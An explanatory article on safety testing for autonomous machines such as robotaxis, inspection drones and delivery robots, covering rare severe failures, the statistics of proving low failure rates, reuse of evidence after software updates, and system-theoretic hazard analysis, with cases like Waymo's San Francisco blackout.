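# Safety Testing for Edge AI: Finding Extreme Failures and Choosing Warning Signals to Monitor After Deployment

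## What edge AI is, and what counts as an extreme failure

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on the device that uses its output rather than in a distant data centre. A phone that transcribes speech offline uses edge AI, and so does a car that steers itself. Safety testing deals mainly with machines like the car, which move through the physical world and act on their own computations. Engineers also call these machines physical or embodied AI. Their worst failures are rare, so a test programme of ordinary length can miss them altogether, and accident counts reveal them only after the harm is done. Developers therefore try to find these failures before release and choose signals that will warn of them after deployment.

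The best-known example is the robotaxi, which carries passengers through city traffic without a driver. Its on-board computer combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to work out what is on the road and plan a path. An inspection drone flies along a power line or under a bridge to photograph cracks and corrosion. It has to keep its distance from the structure in gusting wind, sometimes where the structure blocks radio and satellite signals. A pavement delivery robot carries groceries at about walking pace among pedestrians, dogs and kerbs. It is light and slow, so its worst accidents are rolling into the road or tripping a frail person.

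The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, defines edge AI as AI that performs inference (running a trained model on new data) and decision-making "on or near the device where data is generated". *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025), a survey, uses "edge" to include nearby servers that do a robot's heavy computation, and such a robot still needs its radio link to make decisions. For physical safety, the useful definition is the narrower one, in which the computer making the decisions is on the machine that moves. Even then, developers usually train the model centrally, and the device relies on remote servers for updates, reporting and sometimes help. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on such systems, lists computing power, memory and energy as the limits of running on the device, and IEEE's *Edge AI*,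 a reference page from the engineers' association, adds that a network connection is never guaranteed.

An "edge case" is an unusual situation near or beyond the limit of what the designers planned for, such as a cyclist carrying a mattress. The term is unrelated to edge AI, and a chatbot running in a data centre can have edge cases too.

The newest robots do not fit neatly into the definition of edge AI. Some use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the large models behind general-purpose robots do not fit on the device and depend on cloud computing. A robot arm that relies on such a model has the hazards of edge AI plus the risk of a dropped connection. It can also cause harm without a collision, as in the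 paper's example of a robot that hands uncut blueberries to an infant.

### Four properties that shape the testing

Edge AI often has to act before a person could approve the action. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company has about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles, with a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A message there and back therefore takes 300 to 500 milliseconds, not counting the time a person needs to read it and respond. A car at 50 km/h travels four to seven metres in that time. The staff don't watch the cars continuously. They answer requests that the car sends, so their help depends on the car's software recognising that it needs help. Their answers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a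 federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo says that its cars can reject such advice, but this car did not. Tests of split-second behaviour therefore have to assess the car without remote help, which needs to be tested separately.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Most software can safely halt when it meets something it cannot handle, and several robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their cars seek a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road, when they cannot reach remote staff in time. But a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air falls, and a car can stop in a dangerous place. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu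 came to a halt one evening. Police reported no injuries, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a worse case in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. A robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and it stopped. The software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over to the side of the road with the person underneath. This supposedly safe manoeuvre caused some of the harm. Testers therefore have to continue the test through the fallback manoeuvre, because it has risks of its own.

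Developers never receive data on much of what happens to the machine. One high-definition camera at 30 frames a second produces roughly 187 megabytes of raw data a second, or about 670 gigabytes an hour. Compression shrinks that greatly, but someone still has to decide in advance which moments the machine keeps. Under the Canadian guidance, operators should collect, at a minimum, data such as inference counts, confidence levels, delays and the actions taken, and store the records on the device until a connection returns. These records describe what the model computed, but they may not show what was in front of the camera. If the software never detects a pedestrian, it records no low-confidence reading, so a log without warnings is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

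Finally, a whole fleet runs the same software, so one fault can affect many vehicles at once, whereas a thousand human drivers rarely make the same mistake in the same minute. Suppose that each of 1,000 vehicles stalls on average once in 1,000 days. If the stalls are independent, the operator sees about one a day and sends a tow truck. If they have a common cause, the operator may see none for years and then 1,000 in one afternoon, even though the average stall rate per vehicle is the same.

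A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 came close to the second pattern. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, counts more than 800 Waymo vehicles in the Bay Area at the time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally requests confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and waiting cars added to the congestion. The outage had also hit mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted, so the cars' link to remote staff was least reliable during the hours of greatest need. Some of the stopped robotaxis blocked others, and a comment from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society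 (CIS) suggests that such a jam is difficult to clear for an operator that treats each vehicle as independent.

No single car did anything absurd, and one car at a dark junction would probably have passed its test if a remote assistant had been free to help. The failure arose because the cars all asked for help in the same situation and waited in the same queue. The Wuhan event may or may not be of the same kind. Police spoke only of a "system malfunction", which could mean a flaw in the cars' software or a fault in some central service.

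### Failure, severity and rarity

A machine fails when it does not behave as safe operation requires, even if no part of it has broken. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though everything works as built, because the requirements were incomplete or the technology reached its limit. Koopman and Widen give an example that fits better under ISO 21448. A robotaxi following a long articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it.

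Severity is the extent of the harm, but definitions of harm vary. ISO 26262 counts physical injury to people. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, adds harm to animals and damage to property and the environment. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a lawyer, also want to include harm to society at large, such as delay to a fire engine. They cite 74 reports by San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work, though nobody definitively linked any of them to an injury. By the ISO 26262 definition, the Wuhan stoppage caused no harm. The wider definition is vaguer and harder to score, but it suits testing better because the absence of injuries on that ring road was partly luck.

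Rarity means how often the failure occurs per kilometre, flight hour or delivery. This rate means little without the operating domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to work. A human pilot can see a storm and decide not to fly, but an autonomous machine has to detect for itself that it has left its domain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a detector built with machine learning will make errors in this task too.

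An event that is rare for one vehicle may be routine for a fleet. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so an event that occurs once in ten million miles would happen about every two and a half weeks. The number of different hazards also matters. Koopman and Widen describe a "heavy-tailed" world with a very large number of hazards, each very infrequent. Ten thousand such hazards, each encountered once in 100 million miles, would together produce one encounter every 10,000 miles, and fixing any one of them would hardly change that rate.

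Machine learning makes this worse. Training usually minimises the average error over the examples, and the National Academies report explains that the resulting models tend to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. If conditions change and the rare cases become common, the error rate rises.

An extreme failure is one that is rare in normal operation and has severe consequences. Frequent scrapes do not qualify, since ordinary testing finds them, and neither do rare but harmless glitches. The threshold is a choice that depends on the machine and where it operates. A drone's two-metre fall is minor over an empty field but may be fatal over a playground.

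### Why an average hides the tail

A rough harm score for two imaginary robotaxi systems assigns 1 to a scratched bumper and about 1,000 to a crash with several deaths.

| Over 10 million km | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary accidents | 100, harm 11 each | 99, harm 1 each |
| Extreme accidents | none | 1, harm 1,001 |
| Total harm | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Average harm per accident | 11 | 11 |

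The two systems have the same accident rate and even the same average harm. Only B kills people.

Suppose a developer tests each system for one million kilometres. Each will have about ten accidents. B will have 0.1 extreme accidents on average, so if these occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%. In about nine out of ten such tests, B's accidents will only scratch bumpers, and their average harm will be 1, compared with 11 for A. B will then look eleven times safer than A, even though A never kills anyone.

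More testing of the same kind helps slowly. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, observes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that standard testing can consist mostly of uneventful scenarios and provide little information about how likely failure is. The average also leaves out a value judgment about how much severity should matter. Koopman and Widen argue that the severity of a loss can be an overriding concern whatever its probability. Anyone who accepts that would prefer A even if they knew every figure in the table for certain.

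### From test to release and back

Before release, the developer gathers the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Some of its claims are guesses about the world. The National Academies report says nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects in a test set resemble those the machine will encounter later. UL 4600 therefore requires feedback from the field, including safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims in the safety case.

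The measurements are either lagging or leading indicators. A lagging indicator, such as the rate of injury crashes, measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator changes before the harm does. Near misses, events that came measurably close to an accident, are the usual candidate, but a count of them is useful only if it rises and falls with the number of accidents. In the San Francisco blackout, the number of unanswered confirmation requests could have been a leading indicator, because a growing queue meant that cars would soon be standing still.

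The developer therefore tests the system, releases it within a limited operating domain, monitors the fleet, corrects what goes wrong and tests again. The National Academies report calls the later part of this cycle an "outer loop" and treats it as a requirement for any system in an open world. In this loop, the developer detects what is new, collects data on it, retrains the model and adjusts the controls. The correction may be quick. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) appeared four days after the power failure. Waymo has also issued software recalls, including one for cars that passed stopped school buses.

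The second round of testing is easy to neglect. An update can fix every car in a fleet within days, but it can introduce a new flaw in every car just as fast, so the old tests have to be rerun on the new software. The tests should also change to reflect the incident. After the blackout, testers should simulate several hundred cars in a city without power, with too few people to respond to the cars' requests for help, because testing one car at one dark junction shows little.

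## What statistics can and cannot show about rare failures

Suppose a robotaxi drives *n* test miles without a crash. Its true crash rate may still be above zero, but a high rate is hard to believe, because it would probably have produced a crash. If the car crashes at a constant rate *r* per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of *n* clean miles is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *r* this is very close to e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

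e<sup>−*rn*</sup> = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

The 95% refers to how the method performs over many tests. If the car's true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one test in twenty would finish without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this car's rate is below 3/*n*. Calculating that probability would require an assumption, made before the test, about how likely different failure rates are.

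Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, compare automated driving with the human crash rate in Michigan from 2016 to 2021, which was 3.00 crashes per million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives one million miles. But the benchmark is uncertain. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator, uses 1.86 human crashes per million miles, which raises the requirement to 1.6 million miles. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, pointed out that the result holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human driving.

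Even a car safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the Michigan drivers would average three crashes in a million miles, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74%. A single crash lengthens the test from 1 million to about 1.6 million miles, but it doesn't prove that the car is worse than a human driver.

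Deaths are far rarer than crashes, so testing against a death rate takes many more miles. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen cite a newer American rate of about one death per 74 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 222 million miles. Their British figure of one death per 192 million miles raises it to 576 million. Some crashes kill several people, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, and testing against the fatal-crash rate takes slightly longer.

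Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover 222 million miles in a little over a year, but they do so in public traffic, after release. A developer that has not yet put a fleet on the road still faces the problem that Kalra and Paddock described.

### Measuring a rate takes many failures

Showing that a failure rate is below some limit is easier than measuring the rate. When failures are independent, a count of *x* has a typical random error, or standard error, of √*x*, so its relative error is 1/√*x*. A hundred failures therefore give the rate to within about 10%. At three crashes per million miles, a car must drive about 33 million miles to have that many. The 10% is one standard error, so the true rate will lie outside that range about one time in three. For 10% precision at 95% confidence, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives (1.96/0.1)<sup>2</sup>,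 or 384 crashes, which takes 128 million miles.

Their own examples use a looser precision of 20%. All the figures below are for 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
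| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the benchmark, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At Waymo's pace, the comparison in the last row would take 16 weeks for crashes, 40 weeks for injuries and 53 years for deaths. So a large fleet's injury rate can be measured long before its death rate. Koopman and Widen doubt that anyone yet knows how well milder crashes predict fatal ones.

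The more often a system fails, the easier its failure rate is to measure. In the Michigan simulations, the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. At that rate, observing 100 crashes would take only about 33,000 miles.

These figures also assume that failures are independent, which may not be true in a fleet with shared software. If a fleet killed people at the American rate, but always in bursts of ten, it would still average three deaths over 222 million miles, but only 0.3 bursts. The chance of no deaths over that distance would rise from 5% to 74%, and the fleet would need ten times as many miles without a death to support the same claim.

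### The curse of rarity

Rarity makes the software harder to train as well as to test. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) define the curse as safety-critical events being so improbable that most available data contain little information about them. The rarer the event, the more data a developer needs. They distinguish this from the older "curse of dimensionality", which also affects driving and makes data sparse because a situation has so many variables, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of every other road user.

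A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates, for each example in a batch, which change in the network's parameters would improve its score. It averages these results into a gradient, which sets the direction of the next change. In Liu and Feng's model, examples of uneventful driving contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but each one adds random noise. Only a fraction ρ of the examples, the critical ones, carry any signal. Liu and Feng prove that if uneventful examples are as noisy as critical ones, the variance of the gradient is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program counted only the critical examples.

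If ρ is one in a million, the factor is at least a million. A batch of 10,000 examples then has about a 1% chance of containing a critical event. About 99 in 100 batches contain none, and their updates to the network are only noise with respect to safety. The result assumes equal noise, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible at the start of training.

Developers could address this by training only on critical events, but they would have to find those events first. They would need near misses in which the car did the right thing as well as crashes, because the network has to learn from both. They would also have to pick out the critical part of each crash recording, since everything before the last few seconds may be ordinary driving. Testers also have too few critical events to work with. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent and corrects for this afterwards, but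 it runs into difficulty when a scene has many variables.

### The heavy tail

So far the argument has used a single rate for all failures. But how much developers gain by fixing the failures they find depends on how heavy the tail of rare hazards is. In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drive a billion test miles.

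Suppose two cars are each tested for 1 billion miles, and each encounters a surprise every 1 million miles on average. The first car has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. It encounters every type about ten times, and with luck its developers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. It encounters about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different types. If its developers fix every one, they remove about 1% of the types, and the average distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

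The two cars fail equally often during the test, so their failure rates cannot distinguish them, but the number of repeats can. Almost every failure in the log of the car with 100 types is a repeat of an earlier type, while the car with 100,000 types would have about five repeats in 1,000 failures. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised an estimate based on how often types repeat. The share of recorded failures whose type appears exactly once is roughly the chance that the next failure will be of a type nobody has seen. For the car with 100,000 types, that chance is about 99%. The estimate requires a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same type, and the result can change a lot with the rule.

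Whether real traffic resembles the worse car is an open question, and Koopman himself puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The result also depends heavily on how far each fix generalises. Suppose the 100,000 types fall into 2,000 families of 50, and a fix for one member fixes the whole family. The same 1,000 surprises would then include members of about 39% of the families, and fixing those families would increase the distance between surprises to about 1.65 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, accepts that working out whole classes of unusual situations from road data will help. He is criticising the simpler routine of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on.

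More recent experience gives some reason to doubt that fixes generalise well. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), argues that retraining on an edge case may not fix even that case. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that bad behaviour is hard to remove from "end-to-end" systems, in which machine learning handles everything from sensor input to driving. He also thinks developers need to catch only enough edge cases that the public can accept the risk from the rest, which he expects to take at least a decade.

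There is also evidence that rare situations aren't the main problem. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should check basic driving skill as well as extreme cases. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a heavy tail, because a scene can look ordinary in a crash report and still be new to the software. Koopman's example is a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but stay where it is if a construction worker is holding the pole up. Koopman also says that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. No crash statistics could count against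 him on that definition, so the 90% figure is better evidence about where to test than about whether the tail is heavy.

### Evidence after a software update

Every calculation above assumes that the car stays the same, yet developers keep changing its software. On the strict view, each change resets the mile count to zero, because the earlier miles were driven by different software. In the podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman discusses a fleet with 300 million miles and no deaths. He says "there's no way to know" whether the company has been lucky, or whether it made a change yesterday that left its cars a tenth as safe as a human driver.

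That is true the day after the change but less true a month later. At ten times the American death rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would kill someone about every two weeks. If ordinary crashes increased as well, the increase would be visible within days, since such a fleet covers a million miles in under two days. Restarting the count after each update is therefore practical for crashes but not for deaths. With monthly updates, each version would drive about 17 million miles, and a month without a death would support an upper limit of only one death per 5.8 million miles, 13 times the human rate. Each version would be replaced before it had driven enough miles to show that its death rate was as low as the human rate.

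The main alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which describes how likely the assessor thinks each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. However, an assessor can pick a convenient prior. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a few defensible statements, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors yields. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) extended the method to changed conditions by using a joint prior on the failure rates before and after the change. If the assessor has grounds to believe that the two rates are related, a clean record under the old conditions supports a claim about the new ones.

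*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the usual "all-or-nothing" treatment of old evidence and works through the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The goal is to support the claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence in that claim is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%. The paper equates 1,000 winter scenarios to about 120 summer ones.

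These figures look too high. The paper omits its proof, and some priors meet all the stated assumptions but give lower confidence. One such prior puts 80% of the belief on a summer failure rate of one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000. After the 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence is 83%. The assumptions also allow half of that 20% to describe a car that is flawless in winter and poor in summer, which clean winter driving cannot rule out. If the rest of the belief is arranged suitably, the 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence to only about 85%. A method that reports the lowest confidence among the allowed priors therefore cannot report more than about 85%.

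In either version, most of the final confidence came from the prior belief. With no prior belief, the 3/*n* rule would require 3,000 failure-free scenarios to support the same claim at 95% confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list message from a researcher who works on these methods, defends using prior confidence, arguing that nobody develops a vehicle without abundant precautions. It also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence.

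The assumption that the new situation is "no worse" is hardest to defend for software updates. In the seasonal example the software never changes, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work, so their exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 does not apply to updates. The seasonal claim also had outside support, because adverse scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. A developer has no such statistic for an update. It can rerun the old tests and review the changes, but it will probably miss a new flaw that appears once in 100 million miles.

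Statistical claims about rare failures also depend on sufficiently detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real hazard. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind, but a coarse log would show only four failures, without separating them by kind. They find that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They also say that assuming successive decisions are independent is approximate at best.

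The strict view is the safer default for claims about deaths, because counting miles driven before an update requires a judgment about the update that those miles cannot support. A developer can still limit the harm if that judgment is wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which crash-free driving at a small scale justifies the next, larger stage. If Waymo sent an update to 30 of its 3,000 cars first, a serious flaw would reach 1% of the fleet. But those 30 cars drive only about 40,000 miles a week, and a week without a crash would rule out only crash rates more than 25 times the human rate.

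## Deciding which extreme failures to look for

A developer cannot drive enough miles to meet every rare failure, so it has to decide in advance which ones to look for. The candidates come from structured expert analysis, in which people who know the machine and its surroundings work through the design by a fixed procedure and write down how it could cause harm. Before anyone has built the machine, their list can show that a failure is possible and which assumption currently prevents it, but not how often the failure would happen.

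### Harm without a broken part

ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", divides the cause of such harm into a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. In the definitions that Koopman and Widen summarise, a functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a technical limit of the system. It does no harm until a specific circumstance, the triggering condition, turns it into dangerous behaviour. When the robotaxi drove into the back of the articulated bus, the insufficiency was software that tracked only one half of the vehicle ahead, and the triggering condition was a bus with a joint in the middle.

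The standard also sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a rigid bus | Following an articulated bus, after the crash and before the fix |
| Unknown | Situations that nobody considered but the car would handle | Following an articulated bus, before the crash |

Analysis and testing uncover unsafe situations that the developer didn't know about. The developer then makes them safe by redesigning the system or narrowing its operating domain. This continues until the risk from unknown unsafe situations is acceptably small, but nobody knows how many remain. A developer that has resolved 500 situations may have five or 5,000 left. Koopman and Widen object that the standard depends on developers being able to write a complete enough specification before release.

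Liu and colleagues instead criticise the standard for focusing on the vehicle rather than its effect on traffic. In their example, a car brakes hard to avoid one collision and causes another behind it. ISO 21448 could cover that case, since it defines a hazard by the vehicle's behaviour. It is less useful for failures that involve many vehicles at once, such as the queue for remote help in San Francisco.

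### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed since 2004, is a procedure for finding unsafe situations. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, so the analyst looks for commands that are wrong for the situation, whether or not anything has failed. Two older methods look for failures. With a fault tree, the analyst starts with an accident and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. With failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works out what would happen if each component failed.

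The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the difference. As John Thomas of MIT (2025) explains in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, the lander's legs unfolded as planned, and the vibration made sensors in its feet signal a touchdown. The computer then shut down the engines, as specified, while the craft was still in the air, and it hit the ground at about 80 km/h. The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is only the most probable explanation. In this account, every part met its specification, but the software had no requirement to keep the engines running unless the feet were signalling a landing at that moment. The safety assessment, which relied on fault trees and FMEA, missed this omission.

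Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps, which the example of a delivery robot can illustrate. On a hot afternoon, with a weak mobile connection, the robot has to cross a road 7.5 metres wide at 1.5 metres a second. The crossing takes five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres. A remote operator watches the robot's video and approves each crossing.

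The analyst first lists the losses, meaning anything the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as an injury or a delayed ambulance. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Two examples are a robot in the path of a vehicle too close to stop and a robot still on the road after it should have finished crossing. "Robot on the road" is not a hazard, because the robot has to be there to do its job. "Overheated motor" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself.

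The second step is to draw the control loop, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The on-board computer commands the motors and receives data from cameras and wheel sensors. The operator sends approvals to the computer and receives video. The computer and the operator both act on a model of the road that may be wrong or out of date.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it can be unsafe. For the command "drive forward", these could be:

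- **Not given:** the robot is halfway across, and the computer doesn't tell it to drive on.
- **Wrongly given:** the computer tells it to set off when a car is 20 metres away.
- **Wrong time or order:** the computer tells it to set off several seconds after the operator judged the road to be clear.
- **Wrong duration:** the command ends when the front wheels reach the far kerb, and the back of the robot stays in the road.

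The analyst has to state the context that makes each command unsafe, because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe everywhere. For example, "stop" is safe on the pavement but dangerous halfway across the road.

The fourth step is to explain how each of these could happen. John Thomas lists four places where control can go wrong: the decision, the information behind it, the path of the command, and the machine's response. In each place, the analyst looks for causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. For the robot, a problem in any of the four places could lead to an extreme failure.

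| What goes wrong | Extreme failure | Assumption that must break |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The robot loses its connection halfway across and stops in front of traffic | Stopping is always safe |
| Information | The hot computer slows down to protect itself, processes camera images late and sends the robot out in front of a motorcycle | The robot's model of the road is up to date |
| Command | The operator approves a crossing, but the approval arrives late and the robot sets off in front of a car | An approval is still valid when it arrives |
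| Response | The hot motors reduce their power, and the robot crosses at half speed | The crossing takes as long as planned |

All of these failures can happen without a broken part. At half speed, the robot takes ten seconds to cross, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. If the robot can see only 100 metres, it can correctly judge the road to be clear and still be in the car's path when the car arrives. If an approval arrives three seconds late, the car is 42 metres closer than it was in the view on which the approval was based.

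Most drivers would brake, so the usual result would be an angry driver and a late delivery. A severe result needs a further coincidence, such as a motorcyclist who swerves and falls. But the conditions that must coincide may not be independent. Suppose 5% of crossings take place in extreme heat and 5% with a weak connection. If the two are unrelated, both occur in one crossing in 400. If hot afternoons draw crowds whose phones overload the network, and the connection is weak only then, both occur in one crossing in 20.

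Koopman and Widen mention a mass stranding of robotaxis that was attributed to a concert overloading the mobile network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. The first failure in the table could similarly leave every delivery robot in a district stopped in the road at once, perhaps in front of an ambulance.

Testers can use the assumptions to choose tests, such as cutting the connection at every half metre of the crossing or delaying an approval until a car appears. After release, the developer can monitor the same assumptions. The table also makes some remedies obvious, such as giving each approval an expiry time.

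A full analysis produces far more scenarios than a developer can test thoroughly. Each scenario traces back to a loss, so the analyst can rank them by severity, but STPA doesn't give their probabilities. Scenarios that could kill someone and depend on a single untested assumption are a sensible place to start.

### How far to trust the list

The best check would be to save the analysis before release and later count how many of the fleet's accidents it had listed. The available studies mostly compare methods with one another instead. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students identified more safety requirements with STPA but took longer. The experiment does not show whether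 the extra requirements would have prevented an accident.

John Thomas lists 14 projects in which a newer, more formal version of the fourth step found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. He helped develop that version, and almost any second look at a design will find something new. A fairer test would give another team the same amount of time to use the old version.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a paper on autonomous ships, summarises a study of automatic car braking that found strengths and weaknesses in all four methods tested, including STPA. A study of mobile robots rated STPA above the other method but recommended using both.

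Past accidents are doubtful evidence that an analysis would have found the failure in advance, because it is easy to say afterwards what an analyst could have written. According to Koopman and Widen, the company whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian tried to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. An analyst working through the command "drive" could well have written "while a person is under the car", but we say this knowing what happened. The same is true of the Mars lander.

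STPA's results depend heavily on the analyst, including how they draw the control loop. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) added the development process and the individual machine-learning functions to the diagram. This revealed hazards that ordinary STPA had missed, but the analysis took more time and was more complex. The paper calls the extra hazards unsurprising, since a diagram with more commands has more places for things to go wrong. If the delivery robot's analyst had drawn the robot and its operator as one controller, the diagram would not have included an approval that could arrive late, and the third failure would probably be missing from the table. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes the same weakness in another method, HAZOP-UML, whose results can mislead if the analyst's model of the system is incomplete.

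John Thomas reports, as an observation rather than a measurement, that the formal version makes the results depend less on who does the analysis. A developer can check this by using more than one team. The National Academies report recommends having several teams write requirements independently and treats good agreement among them as an important sign that the requirements are valid.

The overlap between two teams' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all hazards. Since it found 30, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, which leaves about ten that neither team found. The estimate assumes that the teams miss hazards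 independently. Engineers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the number missed is probably higher.

### Ordinary or extreme conditions

Liu and colleagues dispute the belief that testing should focus mainly on rare cases. They argue that modern driving software is hard to interpret and can fail during routine driving. They say that over 90% of crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, citing *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which compares 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones.

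The main text of that article does not give this statistic, which was probably calculated from two other figures in it. About 5% of the automated-vehicle crashes happened near roadworks or an earlier traffic incident, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. If no crash is in both groups, the other crashes make up about 93% of the total.

"Ordinary" is a broad category here that includes rain, in which 11% of the crashes happened. Of the 2,100 vehicles, 1,001 had only driver assistance, which a human has to supervise, and humans were controlling some of the others at the time. Other drivers caused many of the collisions. In 79% of the rear-end crashes between a self-driving vehicle and a conventional one, the conventional vehicle hit the self-driving one from behind.

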